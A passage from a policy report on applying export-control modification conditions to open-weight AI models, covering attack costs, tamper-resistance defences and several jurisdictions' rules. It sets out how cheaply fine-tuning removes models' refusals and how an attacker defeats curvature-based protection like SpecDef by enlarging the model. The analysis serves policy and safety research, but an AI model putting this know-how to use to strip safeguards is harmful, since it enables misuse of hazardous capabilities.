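6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

O'Brien and colleagues report that the attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. The other entries in the table are calculated from their figures, assuming a rental price of 3 dollars per chip-hour and the same speed throughout.

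| Training run | Computation | Rent for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| The attack the models withstood | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations | About 100 dollars |
| The same attack with ten times the text | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | About 1,000 dollars |
| The same text on a model with 70 billion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | About 1,000 dollars |
| Training the small model from nothing on 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | About 180,000 dollars |

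Overcoming the strongest resistance in this literature therefore costs about $100 in rented hardware. The total would be $34 at $1 an hour or $170 at $5 an hour, a difference that doesn't matter in practice. The team says that 300 million tokens is not a large amount.

However well a developer protects these weights, an attacker never needs to spend much more than 180,000 dollars on hardware, because that is enough to train an unfiltered model of the same size (last row). The hardware for a much larger model would cost far more, so tamper resistance could be more useful there.

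The attack failed, so breaking the model would cost more than the estimated hundred dollars. That estimate also leaves out failed attempts. An attacker who tried 20 configurations would pay about 2,000 dollars.

The largest cost missing from the table is the data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to create, about two thousand times the rent in the table. That sum covers texts and questions in three subjects, so the biology texts alone would have cost less, perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Someone who obtains an existing collection pays almost nothing. But the WMDP texts are fairly harmless substitutes for material that would really help with a weapon, and such material is probably much harder to collect.

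A budget in dollars of computing also leaves out skill. An attacker needs to know how to run the training, and enough biology to choose good texts and notice when the altered model is wrong. The team thinks data is more likely to be the bottleneck, but says nobody understands well how the effort of building a dangerous dataset relates to the effect of training on it. If the team is right, a computing budget would misjudge how hard it is to misuse a filtered model.

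### Slowing all later training

A developer can also reshape the weights so that any further training becomes slow. The theory starts from the number of steps that training needs. For a smooth loss, in a standard worst-case analysis, this grows with

(L · d)² / ε²

where L measures how sharply the loss curves, d is the distance from the starting weights to a good solution, and ε is the accuracy required. A defender can try to increase d or L. Rosati and colleagues dismiss the distance, because a trained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks. They also consider trapping the weights in a dead end, but such dead ends are rare and hard to find. That leaves the curvature.

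High curvature slows training because the attacker must take small steps to avoid overshooting. The largest safe step is about 1/L, where L is the curvature, so a developer who multiplies L by 10,000 forces the attacker to take steps 10,000 times smaller. If L is large enough, the steps become so small that they are lost to the computer's rounding.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a related quantity, the condition number κ, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. It defines an "immunised" model in terms of κ, meaning one that is hard to fine-tune for harmful tasks and still useful for others. The analysis covers simple linear models, and the paper also tests the method on deeper networks. In the theory, each training step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/κ of the remaining error, so the error is sure to halve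 within 7 steps if κ = 10 and within about 6,900 if κ = 10,000.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) points out that the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so training may go faster than it suggests. The formula therefore guarantees the person doing the training a minimum rate of progress, but a defender cannot use it to guarantee that training will be slow. A high condition number is necessary for poor training but does not ensure it.

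Rosati and colleagues built their own method, SpecDef, to raise the curvature without changing what the model does. As a simplified example, suppose a model multiplies its input by 2. The developer replaces this with two multiplications, first by 10,000 and then by 0.0002, which give the same result. If a training step then adds 0.001 to the second number, the product jumps from 2 to 12, so ordinary training steps wreck the model.

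In a real model, SpecDef applies this to a few layers. Each layer is a table of weights that stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. The method inflates the largest of these amounts and adds a compensating layer beside the original. This took less than 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. Scores on standard tests changed by at most about one percentage point, even when the method multiplied the chosen amounts by a billion.

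With a large enough multiplier, training failed in every configuration the team tried on language models with 8 and 20 billion weights. The models' text became incoherent within a few dozen steps. Training methods that take curvature into account did not get round the protection either. In a test on image generators, the team removed the ability to imitate Van Gogh's style, and it did not return after 50 rounds of training, whereas it returned within 10 under two earlier protections. The team also tested ten earlier defences for language models, and none withstood ordinary fine-tuning once the team varied its configuration.

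The same paper then proves that the protection does not stop a knowledgeable attacker. If M is the inflated amount, the attacker can reduce it to its k-th root, M^(1/k), by making the model up to k times larger. With M = 10,000, a model up to four times the size brings the amount down to 10. If the developer squares M to 100 million, the attacker can still reach 10 by doubling that limit to eight times the size. Experiments confirmed this pattern. The paper also proves that, under common assumptions, every method that slows training without limit by reshaping weights works through the same amounts, so the attack applies to all of them.

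Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety from security. Slowing training can prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse, and it may help a developer show that it took care, but it does not secure the model against skilled and motivated people.

### What protection costs ordinary users

A downloader who only runs the model would barely notice most of these protections. The figures below come from the inventors, except TAR's training time, which comes from the PATCHER tests.

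| Method | General ability, without and with protection | Extra work for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 68 and 57 percent on unrelated subjects | 2.5 times the time of ordinary safety training |
| PATCHER | Mathematics after fine-tuning about unchanged | 1.6 to 2.3 times the time of ordinary safety training |
| SEAM | 51.6 and 50.8 percent on four tests | About 3 times the time of the same method without the gradient term |
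| Filtering | No overall loss seen outside biology | Less than 1 percent of training computation |
| SpecDef | Changes of about one point at most | Under 15 seconds for 20 billion weights |

These scores don't measure some of filtering's drawbacks. Developers must filter the data before training, so they cannot apply the method to a finished model without starting again. Filtering also removes texts that doctors and vaccine researchers would want a model to have read, and the strictest filter discards any document with two listed terms, whatever its purpose. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to reduce this loss, but they warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect. Their models were also weaker than other open-weight models of the same size, so it is uncertain whether filtering would work equally well on a highly capable model.

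SpecDef, by contrast, leaves the released model almost unchanged but slows all training, whether on a weapons manual or on clinical notes. The hospital could run the protected model but could not adapt it. SEAM and PATCHER keep harmless fine-tuning possible, but only by relying on examples of harmful training that resemble what an attacker will use.

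## Installation without substantial support from the supplier

A product that its users cannot modify still stays under control if they need substantial help from the supplier to install it. An official could apply this condition to model weights without running any tests, by checking what computer the model needs and reading its instructions. The result would depend mostly on the model's size.

### How officials read the condition

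The British *Notice to exporters 2018/07* defines the user as a member of the public and expressly excludes someone from the IT department of a large organisation. A product is unlikely to pass if installing it takes specialist skills, or a special environment that the public cannot generally get, such as specialist cooling or power supplies. It normally fails if only the supplier's technician can install it, and also if its instructions are written for specialists, even when nobody from the supplier helps in person. British officials seem to care less about who gives the help than about whether an ordinary person could install the product.

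Normal customer service doesn't count against a product. A shop may offer optional home installation, the maker may include instructions, and a helpline or website may answer questions from people without technical expertise. Singapore Customs likewise disregards nominal support such as telephone and e-mail help lines. In Britain, graphics cards for home computers commonly pass if their makers intend the general public to install them. Installing one means opening the computer's case, so the test assumes that members of the public are reasonably handy.

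American officials seem more lenient than British officials about business products. BIS accepts that products sold only to businesses can qualify as mass-market, so a program that a company's IT staff install might pass in the United States and fail in Britain.

### A small model on a laptop

The main requirement for running a model is enough memory to hold it:

memory ≈ number of weights × bytes per weight

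Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 8 billion weights and needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Many people run compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the model needs about 4 gigabytes plus some working space, so an ordinary laptop can run it.

A user can install a desktop program such as LM Studio or Ollama in the usual way, choose a model by name, download it and start typing. This takes no specialist skill, special equipment or contact with the developer, so the model would almost certainly meet the condition.

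The developer of the model usually writes neither the desktop program nor the compressed copy. If the developer published only the original files, with instructions for programmers, those files might fail the condition, while a copy that a volunteer packaged the next day would pass. British officials assess each item on its own, so both decisions could be correct. Yet it would make little sense to control the original but not a copy that does the same thing.

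### Kimi K3 on a server

Kimi K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, but Moonshot AI trained it to work with most of its weights at about half a byte each. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, mostly in pieces of about 17 gigabytes.

For efficiency, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on 64 or more linked accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI systems, but fewer will do. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind a free program for running large models, describes eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X chips as the easiest option. Users with NVIDIA's older B200 chips need at least 16. The model barely fits in one NVIDIA server with eight B300s, and Dell's catalogue entry for the model lists only one compatible server, also with B300s.

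Installation takes specialist knowledge. At release, vLLM's software could run this model only as a ready-made package, because it depended on unfinished versions of other programs. vLLM's installation guide, *Kimi K3*, specifies driver versions and recommends several linked servers for real traffic. It warns that on AMD chips, a mismatch between two settings can corrupt the model's output without producing an error. One configuration in NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* requires 32 H200 chips and a cluster running Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines.

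Even the publisher of a hardware guide got the requirement wrong at first, claiming on Moonshot AI's discussion page for the model that eight H100 chips would be enough. Together they hold 640 gigabytes, less than half of what the model needs. Users there estimated that enough new H100s would cost 550,000 to 660,000 dollars. One user proposed linking 16 small desktop machines for about 100,000 dollars, but had not yet got the model running on them.

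Kimi K3 would therefore fail the British reading because of the skills needed to install it. The hardware it needs probably counts against it too, since such servers are normally housed in data centres with their own power and cooling.

| Model | Weights | Memory at two bytes per weight | Memory at half a byte per weight | Likely British result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Passes |
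| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | Uncertain |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Fails |

The middle case is uncertain because some expensive home computers have enough memory for the compressed version. British officials do not treat a high price as a barrier in itself when judging whether an item is on general sale.

### Size as a measure of danger

A model's size is some guide to how dangerous it is. Holding back Kimi K3 while releasing the laptop model would separate a very capable model from a much weaker one. By Moonshot AI's own figures, Kimi K3 correctly answered 93.5 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dombrowski and colleagues found that larger models gain more dangerous capability when someone removes their safeguards.

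The installation condition is a poor guide to hazard among models of similar size. The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained need the same amount of memory and install in the same way, so the condition would treat them alike even though the filtered ones lack the hazardous knowledge of biology.

The condition would also become more permissive over time, even with the same wording, because home computers gain memory and developers get more capability out of the same number of weights. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, Qwen3-8B did clearly better on general knowledge than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model of the same size. Unlike a fixed limit on capability, "easy for the public to install" depends on what the public can buy that year.

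### Compressed versions

Compression lets a model with 70 billion weights run on some home computers, so an authority would have to decide whether to assess the original files or the smallest usable copy. The smallest copy is the better choice, because anyone can make one and share it.

For Kimi K3 this makes little difference, since it is already compressed on release. The company VESSL converted most of the weights to another half-byte format. VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8* reports that the new version ran about 18 percent faster on the same 16 H200 chips, and that its scores on four tests were within the range expected from chance. The new version still does not fit on a server with eight H200s. Even at one bit per weight, which would probably ruin the model, Kimi K3 would take up 350 gigabytes.

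Volunteers can simplify the installation without reducing the model's size. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, published by a user called hudabey, provides the model in a format for programs that run on personal computers, with one command to download it and another to start it. With a large enough drive, such a program could in principle read the weights from the drive as it needs them. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, or about 52 gigabytes at half a byte each. A fast laptop drive reads perhaps 5 gigabytes per second, so each token would take about ten seconds and an answer of 500 tokens nearly an hour and a half.

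The Note covers installation but not speed, so a determined exporter could argue that such a copy qualifies. An official could reply that nobody designed the model to run on a laptop.

### Hosting companies and outside help

An ordinary person can use Kimi K3 without installing its weights. Moonshot offers it through a website and phone apps, and other companies run copies on their own servers. NVIDIA hosts it as a trial service and states that it neither owns nor developed the model. The customer installs at most an app, which would easily meet the condition but contains none of the weights.

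A control on weights might not cover such a service. Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters No. 1159* defines a transfer of technology as disposing of it, or disclosing its content, from a place in Canada to a place outside. A customer abroad who receives only the model's answers has not received the weights. This reading is inferred from the definition, because the notice gives no substantive guidance on software as a service, according to Baker McKenzie's *Canada issues guidance on controlled technology and cloud computing*. A company that sent the weights to a host abroad would more clearly be transferring them.

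Customers can also rent the hardware and install the weights themselves. Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out chips, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for 64 dollars an hour, or 1,536 dollars a day, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. *Kimi K3*, by the rental company Vast.ai, describes ready-to-run templates. When British officials wrote about special power and cooling in 2018, they were probably thinking of equipment on the buyer's own premises. People can now rent a data centre's facilities by the hour, so it is less clear that special power and cooling are unavailable to the public.

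The rental company's help probably doesn't count as support from the supplier. British officials normally take the supplier to be the original manufacturer, the retailer or the distributor, and a chip rental company is none of these. Moonshot provides Kimi K3 "as is" and sends no technicians. On a literal reading, the model could therefore pass because its supplier gives no substantial support, however much support its users need. The British rule about specialist skills would prevent this in most cases, but might not if a template did all the difficult work.

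It is also hard to say who counts as a distributor. Moonshot AI contributed code to vLLM to help it run Kimi K3 efficiently. Its licence refers to "certified inference partners" and requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement above a threshold of 20 million dollars of revenue in any 12 months, counting affiliated companies. A certified partner looks much like a distributor. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by contrast, describes a company running the model "without a partner deal". If only the supplier's help counted, the same service could change a model's legal status when one company provided it but not when another did. A condition for weights would work better if it covered expert help from anyone.

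### What the condition did for encryption

The installation condition comes from the General Software Note, which applies it to ordinary retail software (reproduced in *A Guide to Canada's Export Controls*, 2011), so it probably had little to do with cryptography. Its likely purpose is to separate consumer goods from specialist systems. A supplier that sends technicians to install a system knows who bought it and where it is installed, and can reasonably apply for a licence for each sale, whereas a shop that sells phones to strangers cannot. The British and Singaporean guidance does not give this reason, but the reason is consistent with how officials in both countries treat help lines and technicians.

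Only part of that purpose carries over to weights. Kimi K3 needs specialist equipment to run, but people can download it from a public website as easily as a small model, and its developer need not know who they are or where they run it. Licensing each download would mean identifying every recipient, which would end the open release. Businesses that rent out chips or host the model are the most likely to know their customers, but the installation condition places no duty on them.

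Far fewer organisations can run Kimi K3 on their own equipment than can run a model that fits on a laptop, so a government that wanted to license the use of some open models would find the large ones easier to supervise. That is a practical reason to consider a model's size, although a memory threshold would set a size limit more clearly than a phrase about the supplier's support.

### Easy to install and easy to alter

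The same encryption products tend to meet both the installation and modification conditions, because a compiled messaging app with an installer is easy to set up and hard to change. Model weights have no equivalent of the compiled form. On the day Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced tools for running the model and for training it further.

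Simple packaging probably does little to make a model easier to alter. Desktop programs for running models generally don't train them, and a person who wants to fine-tune a model would normally start from the original files. But a model small enough to run on a laptop needs little memory for fine-tuning too, so most models that met the installation condition would also take little computing power to alter.

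Easy installation matters more once somebody has altered a model and shared the result. In the earlier formula for average cost per user, F/n + d, d is what each person pays to download and run the altered copy. For a laptop model, d is almost nothing, because the same desktop program can usually run it. For Kimi K3 at Hyperstack's price, d starts at 64 dollars for an hour's use. The installation condition would therefore decontrol the models whose altered copies are cheapest to spread. These models' weaker abilities limit the harm, but the extent varies by model.

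The barrier for large models would also fall if somebody offered an altered copy as an online service, a possibility the Combating Terrorism Center raised. At Hyperstack's price, a hundred people splitting the rental equally would each pay 64 cents an hour.

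## How rules on AI models have treated user modification

Since 2023, several governments have written or drafted rules for AI models, and most had to decide how to treat models that users alter after release. Some took into account what a model could do after it was altered, others decided who is responsible for the altered copy, and export officials mostly did not restrict published models.

### Executive Order 14110

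President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the federal government on their training, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. A model also counted if it "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance.

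The Cryptography Note favors an exporter if users cannot easily change its encryption product, whereas the order applied to a developer if users could easily give its model a dangerous ability. Of the three hypothetical models described earlier, the order would have covered the one that had learned the biology and then learned to refuse. It would also have covered the one that had never learned the biology if the specialist training were easy, but not the one too small to learn it.

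The definition's last sentence covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" against the unsafe uses. A developer therefore could not escape the reporting duty by training the model to refuse, and officials did not need to ask how long the refusals would last. Even safeguards that resisted tampering would not have exempted a developer, because the model still had the capability. Resistance to modification helped only if the model lacked the capability in the first place, for instance because its training data had been filtered, and users could not easily add it.

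Nobody had to work out what "easily" meant, because until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized any conditions.

### Published weights under 4E091

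A week before the revocation, BIS had created 4E091, the export entry for model weights. It covered weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Exporting them to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse except for the United States' closest partners. Most companies from those countries could rely on a licence exception.

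One reason BIS gave for the control was that someone who has the weights can remove safeguards more easily. A terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to weights on a public website, but the first note to the entry exempted all published weights.

The agency defended the difference by saying that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups could study the safety of open-weight models, and small companies had built some of the leading translation programs on them. It said the government would watch for growing risks and reconsider if necessary.

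The same note dealt with models that somebody had trained further. A model derived from published weights stayed free unless the additional training exceeded an allowance:

allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 percent of T

The entry defines T as "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", but it has two notes with that number. One explains how to count a model's training operations, and the other concerns the number needed to match the best published model. The ambiguity would have made little difference at the time, because 25 percent of T is larger than the fixed amount only if T exceeds 10²⁶, and BIS knew of no published model trained with that many operations. BIS gave the fixed amount as 2 × 10²⁵ in its explanation of the rule, but the entry itself gives 2.5 × 10²⁵. The entry's figure is exactly a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the error is probably in the explanation.

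Suppose a company takes a published model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and trains it with another 3 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ passes the main threshold and the additional training exceeds the allowance, so the company would need a licence to export the result. If it used only 2.2 × 10²⁵ additional operations, the total would still pass the threshold, but the additional training would be within the allowance and the company would not need a licence. It would not need one in either case if it published the altered weights.

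The allowance applied whatever the purpose of the further training. BIS wanted to protect people who fine-tune open-weight models for useful work, but a large allowance protects people removing a model's refusals just as well. The allowance was nearly two million times the computation O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. It would still be about 20,000 times the computation needed for the same attack on a model a hundred times larger.

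A second note exempted unpublished models from control if they were weaker than the best published one. BIS argued that nobody who wanted to misuse a model would bother to steal a weaker one than they could download. The test compared a model with what was already available, as a calculation of the saving that a weights file offers would. Each stronger published model would therefore have exempted more unpublished ones.

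BIS reprinted the encryption entry in the same rule that added 4E091, including the requirement that users of certain connected civil devices cannot easily change the cryptography. It put no such requirement in 4E091. The condition would have had little effect there, since published weights were already uncontrolled and the owners of unpublished weights do not intend strangers to modify them.

The entry never took practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). After the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive on Anthropic's hosted Mythos and Fable models, the company disabled both worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, according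 to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

The Trump administration's voluntary safety review for new models apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and other companies. He rejects a common argument for the exclusion, that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them in minutes. He replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, and that a safeguard's weakness is no reason to omit it. He adds that a government could keep a model that failed its review off the main download sites and cloud services.

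The argument MacCarthy rejects does little to undermine a review that tests models with their refusals removed. His proposed ban would still leave copies circulating abroad, so he wants China to cooperate.

### Two versions of SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have gone further than any federal rule in requiring developers to consider what users might do. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It would have applied to models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing.

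The bill as introduced in February 2024 contained something close to a modification condition. A developer could avoid most of the duties by determining that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to one, allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety and the possibility of posttraining modifications". A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The bill therefore assumed an expert user, whereas the Cryptography Note leaves the user's skill level unspecified.

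That exemption, like the executive order's definition, depended on capability, so a model could not have qualified just by refusing harmful requests. A model that had never learned the dangerous material would have qualified only if the developer could reasonably rule out that others would teach it. But the bill did not limit how much the experts could spend, and almost any general-purpose model can be taught a good deal with enough money. A cautious developer might therefore never have claimed the exemption. Legislators dropped it before the final vote.

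The version that reached the governor still covered modification, but as part of the developer's duties. It defined a post-training modification as any change to a model's capabilities, including "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior", connecting the model to tools or data, and building it into other software. This is broader than tampering, because a user can connect a model to a search engine without changing the weights. The bill required developers to guard against "unsafe post-training modifications" of the copies they controlled, and to describe how their tests assessed the risks of such modifications. It barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

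The law would have treated a user's fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original model, which the original developer had to consider before release. Responsibility would have passed to the user, as the developer of a new model, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than 10 million dollars. A person who removed the refusals for 200 dollars would have been far below that threshold, so the original developer would have remained responsible.

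Under the bill, developers could have released open-weight models whose refusals were easy to remove, as long as the remaining risk was reasonable. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and it would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Tamper resistance would have been evidence that a developer had taken reasonable care, but it would not have exempted the developer from the law.

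Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law focused on transparency. It also sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and any later training that the developer applies to an earlier model counts toward it. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model.

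### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and their providers must also assess and reduce that risk. Many European companies fine-tune models that others have made, so they needed to know when this would make them providers.

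The European Commission answered in its guidelines on general-purpose models of July 2025. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses computing:

computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original training

If the modifier cannot be expected to know how much computation the original model took, the Commission sets the line at a third of a general threshold instead. The line is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk (a third of 10²⁵) and about 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models (a third of 10²³). A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, so it would document its own training data but not the original developer's. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the line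 at first.

A share of the original computation is a sensible measure of changes that add skill, since a company that uses a third as much computation as the original developer has probably made something new, but it is a poor measure of the removal of safeguards. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.06 percent of the computation used to train their model, roughly 600 times less than a third. Somebody can therefore make a model answer dangerous requests it used to refuse without becoming its provider, although this change may affect the model's risk more than a large and harmless round of training would.

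The Act also gives open-source models a partial exemption that runs against the logic of the Cryptography Note. It frees providers from some documentation duties, but to qualify they must publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so permission to modify helps a provider only where legislators consider the model less dangerous.

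For those more powerful models, the closest European counterpart to a modification condition is in the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act. Developers who sign it commit to safety measures that hold up under pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and that take account of how they release the model. An open-weight developer who signed would have to consider what others could do with the weights. The Code does not specify how much fine-tuning, in training steps or dollars, a safeguard must withstand, and meeting the commitment does not exempt a developer from any other duty.

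### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft of 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. The draft matters for open-weight models because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes three alternative thresholds for large models. A company would need a licence to export a model's core technology if training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if the model had at least 2 trillion weights, or if its abilities were at a "global leading level", which the draft explains as ranking in the world's top ten in mainstream evaluations. The core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, the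 architecture design and methods for training or running the model efficiently.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. The largest training runs used around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four models had passed 2 trillion weights, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The ranking test is the hardest to predict because a model might qualify on overall performance, worldwide use or safety performance, and the draft names no body to compile the ranking.

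Removing a model's refusals leaves its number of weights unchanged and adds almost nothing to the computation, so an altered copy would generally meet the same thresholds as the original. If an evaluator based the safety ranking on how well models' safeguards survived tampering, a model in the top ten might need a licence partly because its developer had made it hard for users to change. The ministries probably did not intend this, but ChinaTalk reads the draft as covering a model that ranks highly on any single measure.

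The proposed rules are much easier on open releases than the thresholds suggest. In answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would receive automatic licences, almost as soon as they applied. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. They also would not cover access through a website, app or programming interface, or lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. The owner of such a device could try to alter the model, and the ministry set no condition about that. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export.

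Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, considered it unclear what the promise of automatic licences would mean in practice (Shivam 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Even a quick filing would give the government advance notice of a release, which no American or European rule on published weights has required for export purposes.

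One part of the draft does depend on a model's behaviour. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would need a licence, with exceptions. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, one exception applies if the developer has taken the necessary security measures and the important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the total, did not substantially improve core research abilities in the field concerned, and do not reappear in the model's answers. A developer might meet the last condition by training the model not to repeat the data, but a user abroad could then undo that training, as users undo refusals. The firm lists no requirement that the model keep this behaviour after modification.

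The consultation ended on 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft and the automatic licences as proposals that companies could not yet rely on. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), posted on 20 November, describes the scope of the controls as unsettled, though the firm probably wrote it before the consultation closed. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences to use model weights abroad, and must continue to do so until the final catalogue takes effect.

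Open releases have continued under this duty. *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong financial news service etnet, repeats a claim from one of the state broadcaster's social media accounts that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading developers, had registered and completed open releases within a week of the announcement. The account had an interest in showing that the system worked.

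Other developers became more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of new models before release. They link these decisions to the draft ban on exporting certain AI tools for attacking critical systems. Commercial reasons may also have played a part. How the companies reduced the abilities matters too, because it is easier to undo extra refusals than to add a missing skill.

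### Whether any rule rewards resistance to change

The rules that put a number on further training all count computation, and they attach different consequences to it.

| Rule | Further training that changes the legal position | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 4E091 (BIS) | More than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 percent if that is higher | The altered model, if unpublished, may need an export licence |
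| SB 1047, final version | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over 10 million dollars | The person who trained it becomes its developer |
| EU guidelines | More than a third of the original computation | The person who trained it becomes a provider for that change |

Computation suits these rules because their main purpose is to identify when somebody has made a new and more powerful model, and companies can calculate it from their own records. But the amount of computation does not show whether a safeguard still works, and removing a model's refusals takes far less of it than any of the rules' thresholds.

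No rule in force or in draft exempts a model from control because its users cannot easily modify it. Executive Order 14110 and the first version of SB 1047 came closest. Both would have excluded a model that lacked a dangerous capability and that others could not readily give one. The order has been revoked, and California's legislators deleted the exemption from the bill. Neither text would have exempted a model because its refusals were hard to remove, since both tests depended on the model's underlying capabilities.

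Two things probably explain the gap. Lawmakers who were content for open-weight models to circulate could exempt them because they were public, as BIS did, so a modification condition would not have exempted any more of them. Those who worried about open-weight models had no accepted measure of how hard a model is to change, and the defences researchers had published kept failing under new attacks. In 2024 no one could name a capable model that would qualify as tamper-resistant, so legislators could hardly have written an exemption for such models.

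As a result, developers gain little under these rules from protecting their weights. Under 4E091, a company that spent twice the usual time on safety training to harden a model would have been as free to publish it as a company that did no safety training. The automatic licences in China's draft likewise depend on open release, and in its answers the ministry did not make them conditional on any safeguard.

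## Writing a modification test for model weights

A government that wanted to reward developers for protecting their weights would have to write a new exemption, since no existing rule contains one it could copy. It could repeat the Cryptography Note's wording, require safeguards to survive an attack of a stated cost, judge the model by what a capable user could turn it into, or accept only weights sealed inside secure hardware. Each version assumes that a control entry covers some models and that those models can no longer be released into the public domain.

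Three hypothetical releases show how the versions differ. The small model has 8 billion weights and ordinary safety training, and runs on a laptop. The filtered model is the same except that its developer removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data. The large model has 2 trillion weights and ordinary safety training, and needs data-centre servers.

### Copying the Note's words

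The shortest version of the test changes one word of the Note: "the safety functionality cannot easily be changed by the user". Officials could apply it without experiments by checking the form in which the supplier delivers the product. British and Canadian officials normally find that encryption source code fails the existing test. Weights would normally fail the new one too, because developers publish them in a format that training programs read and write. All three releases fail. The filtered model also fails, although it lacks the knowledge that worries the regulator.

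A developer might try to pass the test by building the weights into a compiled program. But the program has to load them into memory to multiply them, and a user who controls the computer can copy them from there.

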